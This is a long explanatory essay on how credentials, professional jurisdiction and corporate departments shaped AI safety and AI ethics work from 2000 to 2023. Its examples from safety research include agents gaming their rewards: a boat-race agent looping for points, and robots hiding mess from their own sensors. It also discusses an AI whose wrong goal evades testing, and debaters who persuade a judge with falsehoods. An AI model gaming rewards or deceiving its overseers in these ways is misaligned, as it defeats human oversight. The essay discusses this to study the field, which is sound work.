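# How credentials and corporate job roles shaped what counts as AI safety work

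## Professions, departments and the meaning of "AI safety"

AI safety is work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The harm may be as ordinary as a hiring tool that scores women lower than men, or as extreme as a future system that escapes human control. Some of this work happens in universities, charities and governments, but a large share happens inside the companies that build the most capable models.

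In those companies, AI safety work developed under two names. Responsible AI, also called AI ethics, covers fairness, transparency, privacy and social harm in AI products. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and many of the people drawn to it worry most about catastrophe. People in both fields got their jobs through particular degrees, fellowships and publication records, and they report to particular departments. How much did those credentials and departments influence which problems they worked on?

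It is hard to tell how much credentials and job roles shape AI safety work, because the influence can run in both directions. A company that hires people with doctorates in machine learning and puts them in a research department will probably get machine learning research on safety. But its executives may have wanted that research beforehand and hired accordingly. Sociologists have studied the same problem in medicine, law and librarianship for decades, and their ideas about jurisdiction, credentials and decoupling apply to AI safety with some adjustment.

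### Jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott studied the professions of England, France and America as a single system, whereas most earlier writers had studied one profession at a time. He argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction, an accepted claim to define and handle a kind of problem. To support that claim, an occupation has to diagnose the problem (sort a messy case into a category it recognises), treat it, and reason from the diagnosis to the treatment when the connection is not obvious. Abbott called this reasoning inference. Expertise matters most there, because a manual is enough when the treatment follows obviously from the diagnosis.

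If a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to harm himself, a machine learning researcher may blame a training process that rewarded agreement with the user, and change the training. A lawyer sees the risk of a lawsuit and asks for age checks. The manager who enforces the usage rules sees a breach and adds a filter, while a clinical psychologist may say that the product should refer such users to a person. They could all be right, but the company will pay for only some of these remedies, and the occupation whose diagnosis it accepts gets the staff.

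Abbott reserved the word "profession" for occupations that could expand by "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". Professions can also lose areas of work. *The system of professions* (2019), a knowledge-management specialist's review of Abbott's book of the same name, retells his history of librarians. Cataloguing was once an esoteric skill, but librarians codified it and the work passed to clerical staff. Google later took over much of information retrieval. AI safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, seem open to the same change, because once a test is scripted, anyone can run it without the researcher who designed it.

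Social workers are now making a jurisdictional claim on AI. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) presents their methods as transferable to technology teams and policy institutions. The obstacle is the lack of a matching credential. The US National Association of Social Workers lists credentials in fields such as addictions, hospice care and military service, but none that names technology, informatics or AI. The paper suggests a comparison with nurses, who built a credential in informatics, and with psychologists, who by its account already control entry to some clinical product and AI safety roles.

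Abbott argues that occupations press such claims in the courts and legislatures, before the public, and in the workplace. Doctors successfully defend their claims in all of these. AI safety has no equivalent of the medical licence, so its disputes mostly take place at work, where an executive can settle one by moving a team. According to the 2019 review, Abbott's theory has many variables and no formula for weighting them, so it can predict where a contest will occur but not who will win.

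### Who may use the name

The meaning of "AI safety" is contested. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by broadening their subject to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The broadening succeeded but diluted the original concern, so some of them popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the focus on extinction. By this account, "AI safety" has since come back into use as shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a wider set of concerns. Meanwhile, the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated it with "wokeness", which led to some rebranding as "AI security". This history is the recollection of one participant, who belongs to the existential-risk camp.

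In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad use of the term. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, surveillance and misinformation then counts alongside work on bioterrorism and autonomous agents. The definition still excludes research with other aims, such as work on whether an AI system exercises power legitimately or on explanations that people have a right to.

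Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most safety researchers would accept this definition, the Safety Conception, if asked, but many use a different one. One alternative, the Catastrophic Conception, restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The philosophers find it in the AI Alignment Forum's explanation of why it exists, and in an influential 2021 definition by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". The other, the Engineering Conception, makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. This excludes conceptual arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, as well as proposals for licensing laws.

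Their explanatory argument for the broad concept is that central technical work, such as making models robust to attack or studying their internal workings, mostly uses present models and applies to harms of any size. A language model's hate speech and its bomb instructions both result from the properties of the text it learned from. A definition that covers only catastrophe would therefore split single research programmes. Their practical argument compares a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that exclude or downgrade some projects before ranking begins. Early exclusion can lose useful projects and experts. It also works as gatekeeping, because two teams could run similar experiments on a current model and only the team already worried about future catastrophe would present the result as safety research.

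They therefore conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, and that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on catastrophic risks would then lose its automatic priority, but argue that it would still come first wherever it promised to prevent more harm. They suspect that it often would not. Their argument depends on someone being able to rank projects by the harm they will prevent, which nobody can do well for an unprecedented disaster. A manager choosing between work on a measured bias in a current product and work on a speculative failure in a model two years away has an obvious incentive to fund the bias work. A separate team with its own budget is a crude way to protect research that would otherwise lose funding. The same reasoning supports a separate budget for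 ethics staff in a company that favors work on catastrophic risks.

Research on AI ethics and research on AI safety mostly proceed separately. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from the safety literature. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers substantially connected the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side. Most papers in any specialism ignore neighbouring fields, so the figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want joint work on shared problems, but they do not press for merging the communities, which may be neither feasible nor desirable, since a forced synthesis would dilute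 the independent lines of inquiry that separate groups can pursue.

Abbott's theory would lead one to expect the claimants to fight until one of them wins control of the work or they agree to divide it. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper by Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal for the August 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, describes a looser arrangement in which AI safety is a "space between fields", a trading zone where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange resources. On this view, AI safety's ambiguities are useful to the people in it rather than signs of immaturity or deception. The abstract outlines an analysis of safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom, in which researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities to companies, and a study of job advertisements. The abstract gives no figures, so the claim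 is a proposal for now.

Eyal and Thieser analysed 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, according to the notice for an earlier talk they gave in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). They found employers asking for both academic rigour and industry innovation, and for both independent thought and teamwork. Many advertisements outside AI also ask for independence and teamwork, so without a comparison group it is hard to attribute these contradictions to AI safety in particular. The claim about ambiguity is stronger. If everybody gains from leaving the term's meaning open, nobody has much reason to fix it with a licence or a standard degree, and each employer can define it as it likes.

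### Credentials

A credential is a degree, certificate, fellowship or publication record that employers treat as proof of fitness for a job. The usual economic explanation for rising education requirements is that jobs have become more demanding. A rival tradition starts from Max Weber's idea of social closure, in which groups improve their position by monopolising resources and excluding outsiders, whom they can define by almost any attribute. *Symbolic closure* (Tholen, 2016) traces this idea through a century of sociology. In 1979 Randall Collins applied it to American higher education. He argued that people learn managerial and professional skills mainly on the job, and that educated people write job requirements that exclude anyone without the right vocabulary, ideals and degrees.

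Occupations can also pursue closure collectively. Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), described professionalisation as, in part, a movement to gain social status. She called this the "professional project". *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) defines it as a systematic attempt to turn scarce cultural and technical resources into secure social and financial rewards, usually by controlling who may enter the profession. *Boundary work and social closure* (Nicholls, 2025) lists methods of closure that health professions have used, including examinations, limits on training places and the culture of a closed club. AI safety fellowships, which are short training programmes with few places, appear to fit this list, but a programme may be small only because it has too few mentors.

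All of this theory came from studying occupations with associations and licences. In *Professions Today*, a later essay on what she had got wrong, Larson asked whether sociologists should merge the study of professions with the study of knowledge-based occupations in general. AI safety is a reason to do so, because it has experts and gatekeepers but no register of members.

The skills explanation also has supporting evidence. Tholen rejects the idea that demand for degrees rose with the technical requirements of jobs, but he also reports graduates' lasting earnings premium, which economists cite as evidence for it. In AI safety, both accounts can be true of the same job advertisement. Somebody who has never trained a model will struggle to run experiments on one, so requiring research experience selects for skill, but it also excludes the psychologist who would have chosen a different experiment.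 Other requirements are harder to explain by the work itself. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, examined 14 postings for researchers on policy, governance and social questions. The postings heavily emphasised communication, and the work included translating between research, product, policy and legal teams, yet just over half listed a PhD. The best test is how well people hired without the usual credential do the job. If they do it equally well, the credential mainly served to restrict entry.

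### Decoupling

A well-qualified safety worker may still change nothing, and Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a general reason in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations survive partly by having the structures that outsiders expect, but those structures often conflict with efficient daily work. Managers respond by keeping the structure and inspecting the work less closely, which they called decoupling. They give the example that "hospitals treat, not cure, patients", meaning that a hospital can count treatments and try to ignore its cure rate.

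Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to appraise. A safety team's output is often an accident that does not happen, which is very hard to appraise. They also observed that organisations decouple by delegating to professionals, which ties the idea to credentials. An executive can hire a respected expert and point to the hire without ever looking at what the expert recommends. This can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations run on good faith, with committed staff making things work behind the scenes.

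Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more prevalent and more consequential now that outsiders demand accountability. Suppose a company promises a safety review before every model release. Skipping the review whenever a launch is late would be policy–practice decoupling, which interviewers have reported among corporate AI ethics staff. Means–ends decoupling would occur if staff held every review on time but used tests that failed to predict the harm users later suffered. This can happen even when people sincerely try to meet the goal. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, cite a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources and still missed the project's goal.

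Bromley and Powell expect the means–ends gap to complicate internal structures, cause perpetual reform and divert resources from core goals. A company that reorganises its safety staff every year may be showing perpetual reform, or it may just be growing fast.

### Departments

A safety worker can sit in at least six places in a technology company, and executives reward each of them for something different.

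| Department | What executives tend to reward | Safety work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Research | New results, publications, better models | Experiments, new training methods |
| Product | Launches, users, revenue | Fixes that are ready by the release date |
| Legal and compliance | Few lawsuits and fines, records that satisfy a regulator | Documented reviews and sign-offs |
| Policy | Good standing with governments | Public commitments, briefings, comments on draft laws |
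| Trust and safety (the staff who handle abuse of a service) | Fewer violations, quick handling of complaints | Usage rules, filters, account bans |
| An executive's office | Progress on that executive's priorities, the company's reputation | Company-wide principles, rulings on hard cases |

These tendencies follow from each department's purpose, but a determined manager can depart from them. Reporting lines also matter. A central team serves the whole company from outside the product groups. It can object to a product without offending its own boss, but it may learn of the product late and have no power over the schedule. Embedded staff report to the managers whose products or research they review. They know the system well, but the manager whose launch they might delay also reviews their pay.

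A company can intervene in its training data, the model, the application or its own policies, and where it intervenes also limits whose knowledge it uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* argues that risk managers draw on a narrow range of methods and expertise because they lack a framework for comparing these points of intervention. A company that treats safety as a property of the model will look for people who can test models, and will have no obvious role for a sociologist who studies how a welfare office uses one.

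### From the job to the work

Together, these ideas suggest that a job could shape AI safety work through who gets hired, which deadlines take priority, what staff can measure, and whether the team lasts.

Admission to the field shapes AI safety work before anyone starts a job. Job advertisements are the most plentiful evidence about it. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, for instance, draws on the safety and security listings of 80,000 Hours. Advertisements record what employers asked for, but not whom they hired or what those people did at work.

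Deadlines affect which problems people choose, because staff on a launch schedule have reason to prefer questions they can answer before the launch. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication he had been "relatively well-insulated" even as the commercial organisation was starting up. This is one researcher's recollection of a research post, and an embedded product reviewer at OpenAI might remember those years quite differently.

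Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. A worker whose promotion depends on showing improvement will lean towards harms that are easy to measure, for example by the share of forbidden requests a model refuses.

Closing a team ends its projects or scatters them. The expectation of closure may matter more, because people who doubt that their team will exist in two years avoid three-year projects. It also leaves fewer traces, since projects that were never started don't appear in any announcement.

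Each of these effects has other possible explanations. People may have brought their existing interests to their jobs. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found a close-knit safety community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and in longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. A recruit from that community might work on catastrophic risk whichever department hired them. Following individuals through job changes would test this. Prior interest is the better explanation if they keep the same topic, while the job becomes more plausible if their topic changes when they arrive.

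Funding may also have shaped what counts as AI safety work. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) felt that a conference meant to unite the two communities still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". If a grant or a new budget came before the hiring, the job may simply reflect the funder's preference. A department that keeps its structure while its funder changes is even more informative, because it helps separate the effect of funding from that of the department's structure.

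Laws and public scandals both put outside pressure on companies, but they leave different patterns of activity. A statute binds companies with quite different organisation charts on the same date. If they all start the same work, the law is enough to explain it. If the work differs depending on whether lawyers or researchers received the task, the department also influenced it. A scandal should produce a burst of activity even in companies without a safety team, and that activity should fade with the news coverage unless it is part of someone's job to continue it.

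Changes in the technology are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Researchers couldn't study how users talk a chatbot out of its rules until capable chatbots existed. University researchers are a rough control group, since they have no product launch deadlines. If they turned to the same problems in the same months as company researchers, corporate roles are probably not the reason. The comparison is imperfect because companies also fund academic research and hire university graduates.

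The clearest evidence that job roles shape safety work would come from a reorganisation made for unrelated reasons, such as general cost-cutting, that put the same people with the same budget under a new manager. Such cases are rare, since executives seldom move a safety team without a view about what it does. More often, a scandal leads to a law, the law creates a compliance post, and the person in the post spends years producing documents. A research group given the same law might have spent those years running experiments, so the post may have shaped the work even though it did not prompt the law.

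## From independent institutes to machine learning teams, 2000 to 2019

When Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, no university offered a degree in AI safety and hardly anyone would pay for work on it. Yudkowsky was self-taught, had no high school diploma or university degree, and made his case in essays. From 2006 he published many of them on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and later led to the forum LessWrong. People who wrote well on these sites could get noticed by the few organisations that were hiring.

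### Entry without a degree

The Singularity Institute ran annual public summits from 2006 to 2012 and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it shifted in 2013 from outreach to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. MIRI found recruits at workshops where participants tried the open problems together. Nate Soares, a Google software engineer who read LessWrong, attended a workshop, joined the staff in 2014 and became executive director in 2015.

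The problems suited people like this because they required mathematical ability and time but no laboratory, data or supervisor. One problem concerned a program that may rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. To approve a successor that reasons as it does, the program would have to prove that everything its own proof system proves is true, and no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can do that. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 essay from MIRI, credits Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with turning a toy version of part of this problem into mathematics. Its other example is "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that two identical reasoners should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Workshop participants made the idea precise by studying programs that read each other's source code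 and look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

MIRI chose technical research partly for the people it would attract. In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained the choice in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that became the field's largest funder. He said technical research drew stronger thinkers than strategy research did and got more traction with academics. He also thought nobody else would do it. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

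FHI was under different pressures because it belonged to a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and hired three researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg, one of the three, wrote the institute's official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, which limited whom FHI could hire, and that staff felt they had to write "academically legible" papers. They also took on less relevant research to cover costs. Sandberg wrote this after Oxford had closed the institute, which gave him some reason to remember the constraints, but the early output fits his account.

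FHI was still able to turn toward AI within the philosophy faculty. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew it and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The faculty probably influenced the form of FHI's work more than its subject. Philosophers can publish long arguments about machines that don't exist yet, and FHI was good at such arguments, including those about how to compare risks to the whole human future and which present decisions might affect it.

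### Five problems for machine learning researchers

*Superintelligence* brought the subject many readers, but few machine learning researchers could see what they were supposed to do about it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them five problems to work on. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. All five problems concerned accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by an AI system's poor design, and the paper grouped them by where the design went wrong. The designers might choose the wrong objective, or choose the right one but find it impractical to check often. The system might also do damage while it was learning, or because it had learned from the wrong data. The paper illustrated each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

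**Negative side effects.** If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its way. They can add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything that might break. Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state and the starting state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying something heavy. They proposed an experiment in a toy world with a block to move and many vases, rearranged at random in each episode, to test whether the agent avoided the vases without being told to.

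A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, which is an example of reward hacking. Earlier work on this problem was mostly theoretical and included the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues proposed building simulated worlds in which such tricks arise naturally, for instance because the agent can alter the light around it. A successful learning method would keep pursuing the external goal in many of these worlds.

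Scalable oversight is a problem when, for example, a cleaning robot's owner may be able to recognise a good job but has no time to inspect every room. The paper treats this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and sees its reward on only some attempts, although its score depends on all of them. A researcher could start with the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, reveal the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts, and compare the agent's learning speed with that of an agent that always sees the reward. The researcher could then repeat the test on Atari games.

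The problem of **safe exploration** is that the robot has to try new ways of mopping but should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Researchers had already published a good deal on this, and much of that work did not use deep neural networks. Amodei and colleagues wanted a shared set of toy environments with many different kinds of trap, so that an agent could not pass by memorising a few of them.

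**Distributional shift** occurs when a model learns from data with distribution *p₀* and is then used on data with distribution *p\**. For example, a robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office. The model should either perform well on the new data or detect that it is performing badly. One method gives each training example the weight *p\**(*x*)/*p₀*(*x*), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting. The suggested experiment was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and make its confidence match its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

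These proposals turned worries into work that a doctoral student could finish. Most came with an environment, something to measure and an obvious method to beat, which is roughly what machine learning conferences expect of a paper. Amodei described this as deliberate in an August 2016 podcast (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking but wanted to stay with systems that people were building or soon would be. He thought the paper was well received because it presented the problem in a way that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, praised it.

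In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) contrasted the paper with most earlier discussion, which he called "very hypothetical and speculative". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone and thought its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation.

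### The first laboratory teams

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and began testing the problems on real agents. A few months later, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017) presented examples of reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift from Universe. On this platform, agents played games and used websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In the best-known case of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race.

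In 2017, DeepMind's safety researchers released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small two-dimensional puzzles close to the toy worlds called for in the 2016 paper. One puzzle, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), requires the agent to reach a destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly. In 2018, DeepMind's Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed a new division of the field into specification, robustness and assurance, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates with a robot vacuum cleaner. Specification covers a vacuum that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, and robustness covers one that breaks an unfamiliar vase. Assurance covers whether people can understand the machine and switch it off. The laboratory agenda was already growing, since assurance included transparency, which the 2016 paper had left to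 a list of related topics.

In 2017 the two teams jointly published a method in which people watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method put scalable oversight into practice, and laboratories later used the same approach to train chatbots.

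Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The center let students work on safety while earning an ordinary doctorate in computer science. Some of its best-known research was mathematical. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, and the robot has to infer it from the person's actions.

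A doctorate in machine learning became the usual way into research scientist posts, mainly because the new teams were part of research laboratories that already hired that way. Engineers could qualify with strong programming skills. The founders had less conventional backgrounds. Amodei's doctorate was in biophysics, and Chris Olah, who shared first authorship of *Concrete Problems*, had no degree. Their published work and jobs at Google Brain served as their credentials.

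### Proofs or experiments

Amodei and Steinhardt had been arguing for statistical methods since at least 2013, when they put their case to Yudkowsky in a conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed. Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand good draws from a barrel tell you about the next draw from the same barrel, but he didn't think an AI that had rewritten itself or become superintelligent would still count as the same barrel. He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which has made people happy 10,000 times because that was its only way to get smiles. Once it can produce smiles directly, it no longer needs to make people happy. Its goal was wrong all along, but testing didn't reveal this. Yudkowsky worried less about false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions that help correct them, and nothing similar corrects a bad goal.

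Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI that brittle would fail long before it became powerful. Amodei suggested that safety and basic competence might be correlated. Yudkowsky replied that competence was necessary for safety but not sufficient. They also disagreed about proof, which Steinhardt thought was poorly suited to complicated environments. He said engineers can rely on tight assumptions about a Mars rover partly because space has so little in it. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that the system's reasoning would survive each self-modification, since even a small chance of error would add up over many of them. Like Steinhardt, he did not want to prove theorems about the outside world.

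By 2016 Amodei argued mainly for the value of an "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers guess that a system has a problem, test the guess, find that it was partly wrong, and try again. MIRI's kind of theory had no such loop. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for a case where a complete formal description of an ideal reasoner had helped someone find or fix a fault in a real AI system, and found none. Defenders of the theory could reply that basic science often takes decades to pay off, and that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes they can't foresee.

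I would not call either side refuted by the work of these years.

The boat race confirmed theorists' prediction that agents would exploit badly written rewards. But a clear result on a 2017 agent was weak evidence about a far more capable one. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on such results still applied, although he had no better way to check a neural network.

### A job for social scientists

The most prominent attempt to widen entry to the field came from inside OpenAI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, starts from a problem with the plan to train AI on human judgements. People are biased and often lack the knowledge to judge an answer, and machine learning expertise isn't enough to determine how much this matters.

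Irving and Askell focused on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that honest arguments would win. They expected a good judge to reach better answers through debate than she could alone, and a poor judge to reward persuasive falsehoods. Language models in 2019 could not yet debate well enough to test this, so they suggested using people as both the debaters and the judge.

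Irving and Askell had tried debate informally. In one game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. One debater lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the disagreement into a smaller and smaller part of the picture. A debate between experts on theoretical computer science went worse, because the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In a second debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them got it right. Irving and Askell did not treat these games as data, because human liars might be worse at lying than a trained AI, which would make debate look safer than it was.

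The job was to design and run careful experiments on human judgement. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and Askell said the company was hiring full-time social science researchers to do it. Many people in the effective altruism movement later took the article's title to mean that AI safety had room for social scientists of every kind and level. The article had encouraged this a little by naming fields from social psychology to law. But a computational cognitive scientist who looked for such jobs estimated that zero to two opened each year, for people with a doctorate, experience of large human experiments and the ability to program. An applicant for one at DeepMind was reportedly asked about neural networks, coding and algorithms in early interviews, but not about research on people.

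Anyone hired would have studied the human part of a training method that machine learning researchers had designed. The job was open to people with a new kind of credential, but it gave them little say over which problems counted as safety.

### The credential or the technology

Deep learning's success could explain the turn to experiments even if credentials played no part. Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, DeepMind's agents then learned to play Atari games from screen images, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Several of the experiments in the paper would have made little sense five years earlier.

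Individual careers give this explanation some support. Amodei and Steinhardt held their views in 2013, before the laboratories had safety teams for them to join. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, had developed a probabilistic logic from a MIRI workshop in 2012. By 2015, while still a doctoral student at Berkeley and before he had a laboratory job, he had switched to writing essays about how people could supervise learning systems. The paper's section on oversight draws on one of them. Jan Leike's career is better evidence that jobs influenced research. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of idealised agents, joined DeepMind in 2016, and within a year was co-author of the experiments with human comparisons. But deep reinforcement learning was growing quickly at the same time, so his case isn't strong evidence either.

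Researchers responded to the technology in different ways, however. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the fastest route to advanced AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow methods, but MIRI still chose mathematics. In 2016 it published an agenda about machine learning systems, which it also approached mostly through theory. Deep learning seems to have changed nearly everyone's research topics, but the researchers' own training is a better guide to the methods they used.

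The credentials of the people who judged the research also mattered. Sandberg recalls that FHI members began to publish at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Open Philanthropy asked computer science professors to review MIRI's papers, and their lukewarm reviews increased its doubts about the work. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's advisors might have led it to prefer experimental research even without these reviews, but they were machine learning researchers too.

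Professional training probably most affected how researchers described failures. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and Amodei cited this as one of the incidents that drew him to safety. He treated it as a case of distributional shift, in which the training data contained too few people with dark skin and the classifier should have assigned its label low confidence. Someone with a different background might have asked who chose the data and why nobody caught the error before launch. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a broader criticism of this kind. It matches three of the five problems with real cases and finds aspects of each that the original framework does not adequately address, because that framework sorts failures by where the technical design went wrong. Machine learning researchers could build a better-calibrated classifier and publish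 the result, but changing how Google tested its products or who could delay a launch was the job of other employees.

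## Corporate AI ethics jobs and what their holders could work on, 2016 to 2023

Much of the public saw the failure of Google's photo app as a case of a company not checking its product, and more such stories followed. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a risk score used by American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misjudged about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misjudged more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. That spring the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Thousands of Google employees also protested that spring against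 a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military.

Companies responded first with principles. Google published its own in June 2018, a few days after telling staff that it would not renew the drone contract. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Most of them agreed at a high level, but they gave engineers little guidance on what to do differently. Companies then hired people who might know. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, traces this hiring largely to the "techlash", the public turn against technology companies. Companies took on social scientists for research and compliance, and engineers to build technical fixes for unfair models.

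### Ethics owners

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called the people in these jobs "ethics owners". In Silicon Valley, owning a project means being responsible for it across several departments without having sole charge of it. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and also drew on their own fieldwork. Most of the 17 led teams and had a strong background in computer science. A few had business or social science degrees, and one came from the humanities.

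Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. The scandals therefore came before the jobs and set much of their early agenda. The interviews are more useful as evidence of what happened to a problem once someone inside the company was responsible for it.

One ethics owner at a business-software company had spent decades in engineering and management. She gave talks, ran workshops, reviewed products and worked on turning the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out customers. Few of her peers could say where in the company such work belonged, because lawyers, content moderators, policy staff and researchers already did similar work. Some debated whether to report to a chief technical officer or to the chief lawyer. In practice, ethics came to mean whatever the company could do but was not yet doing. In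 Abbott's terms, the ethics owners' jurisdiction was the work that established departments had left over.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in technology companies limited what ethics owners did. One was meritocracy, the belief that people succeed through ability, which made it natural to assume that a good engineer would also be a good judge of ethics. Interviewees sometimes presented engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm was technically realistic, which left engineers free to dismiss it. Companies also favoured codes, checklists and training, which help individuals make better decisions but do much less about harms that follow from how the company makes its money, since no individual engineer decided that.

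**Technological solutionism** is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the interviewers that a company would have no issue with its AI if it curated its data, checked for fairness and kept good records. This approach works well for bias in a dataset, but it can't settle whether a police force should have face recognition at all, because that question is just as pressing when the system is perfectly accurate.

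**Market fundamentalism** is the belief that the market rewards the best products and sets the limit of what a company can afford to do. Ethics owners felt pressure to propose only practices that would not reduce revenue. A senior research leader said people would ignore a review that seemed to hinder their work without adding value, because they were not required to take part. An executive worried about following rules that competitors did not follow.

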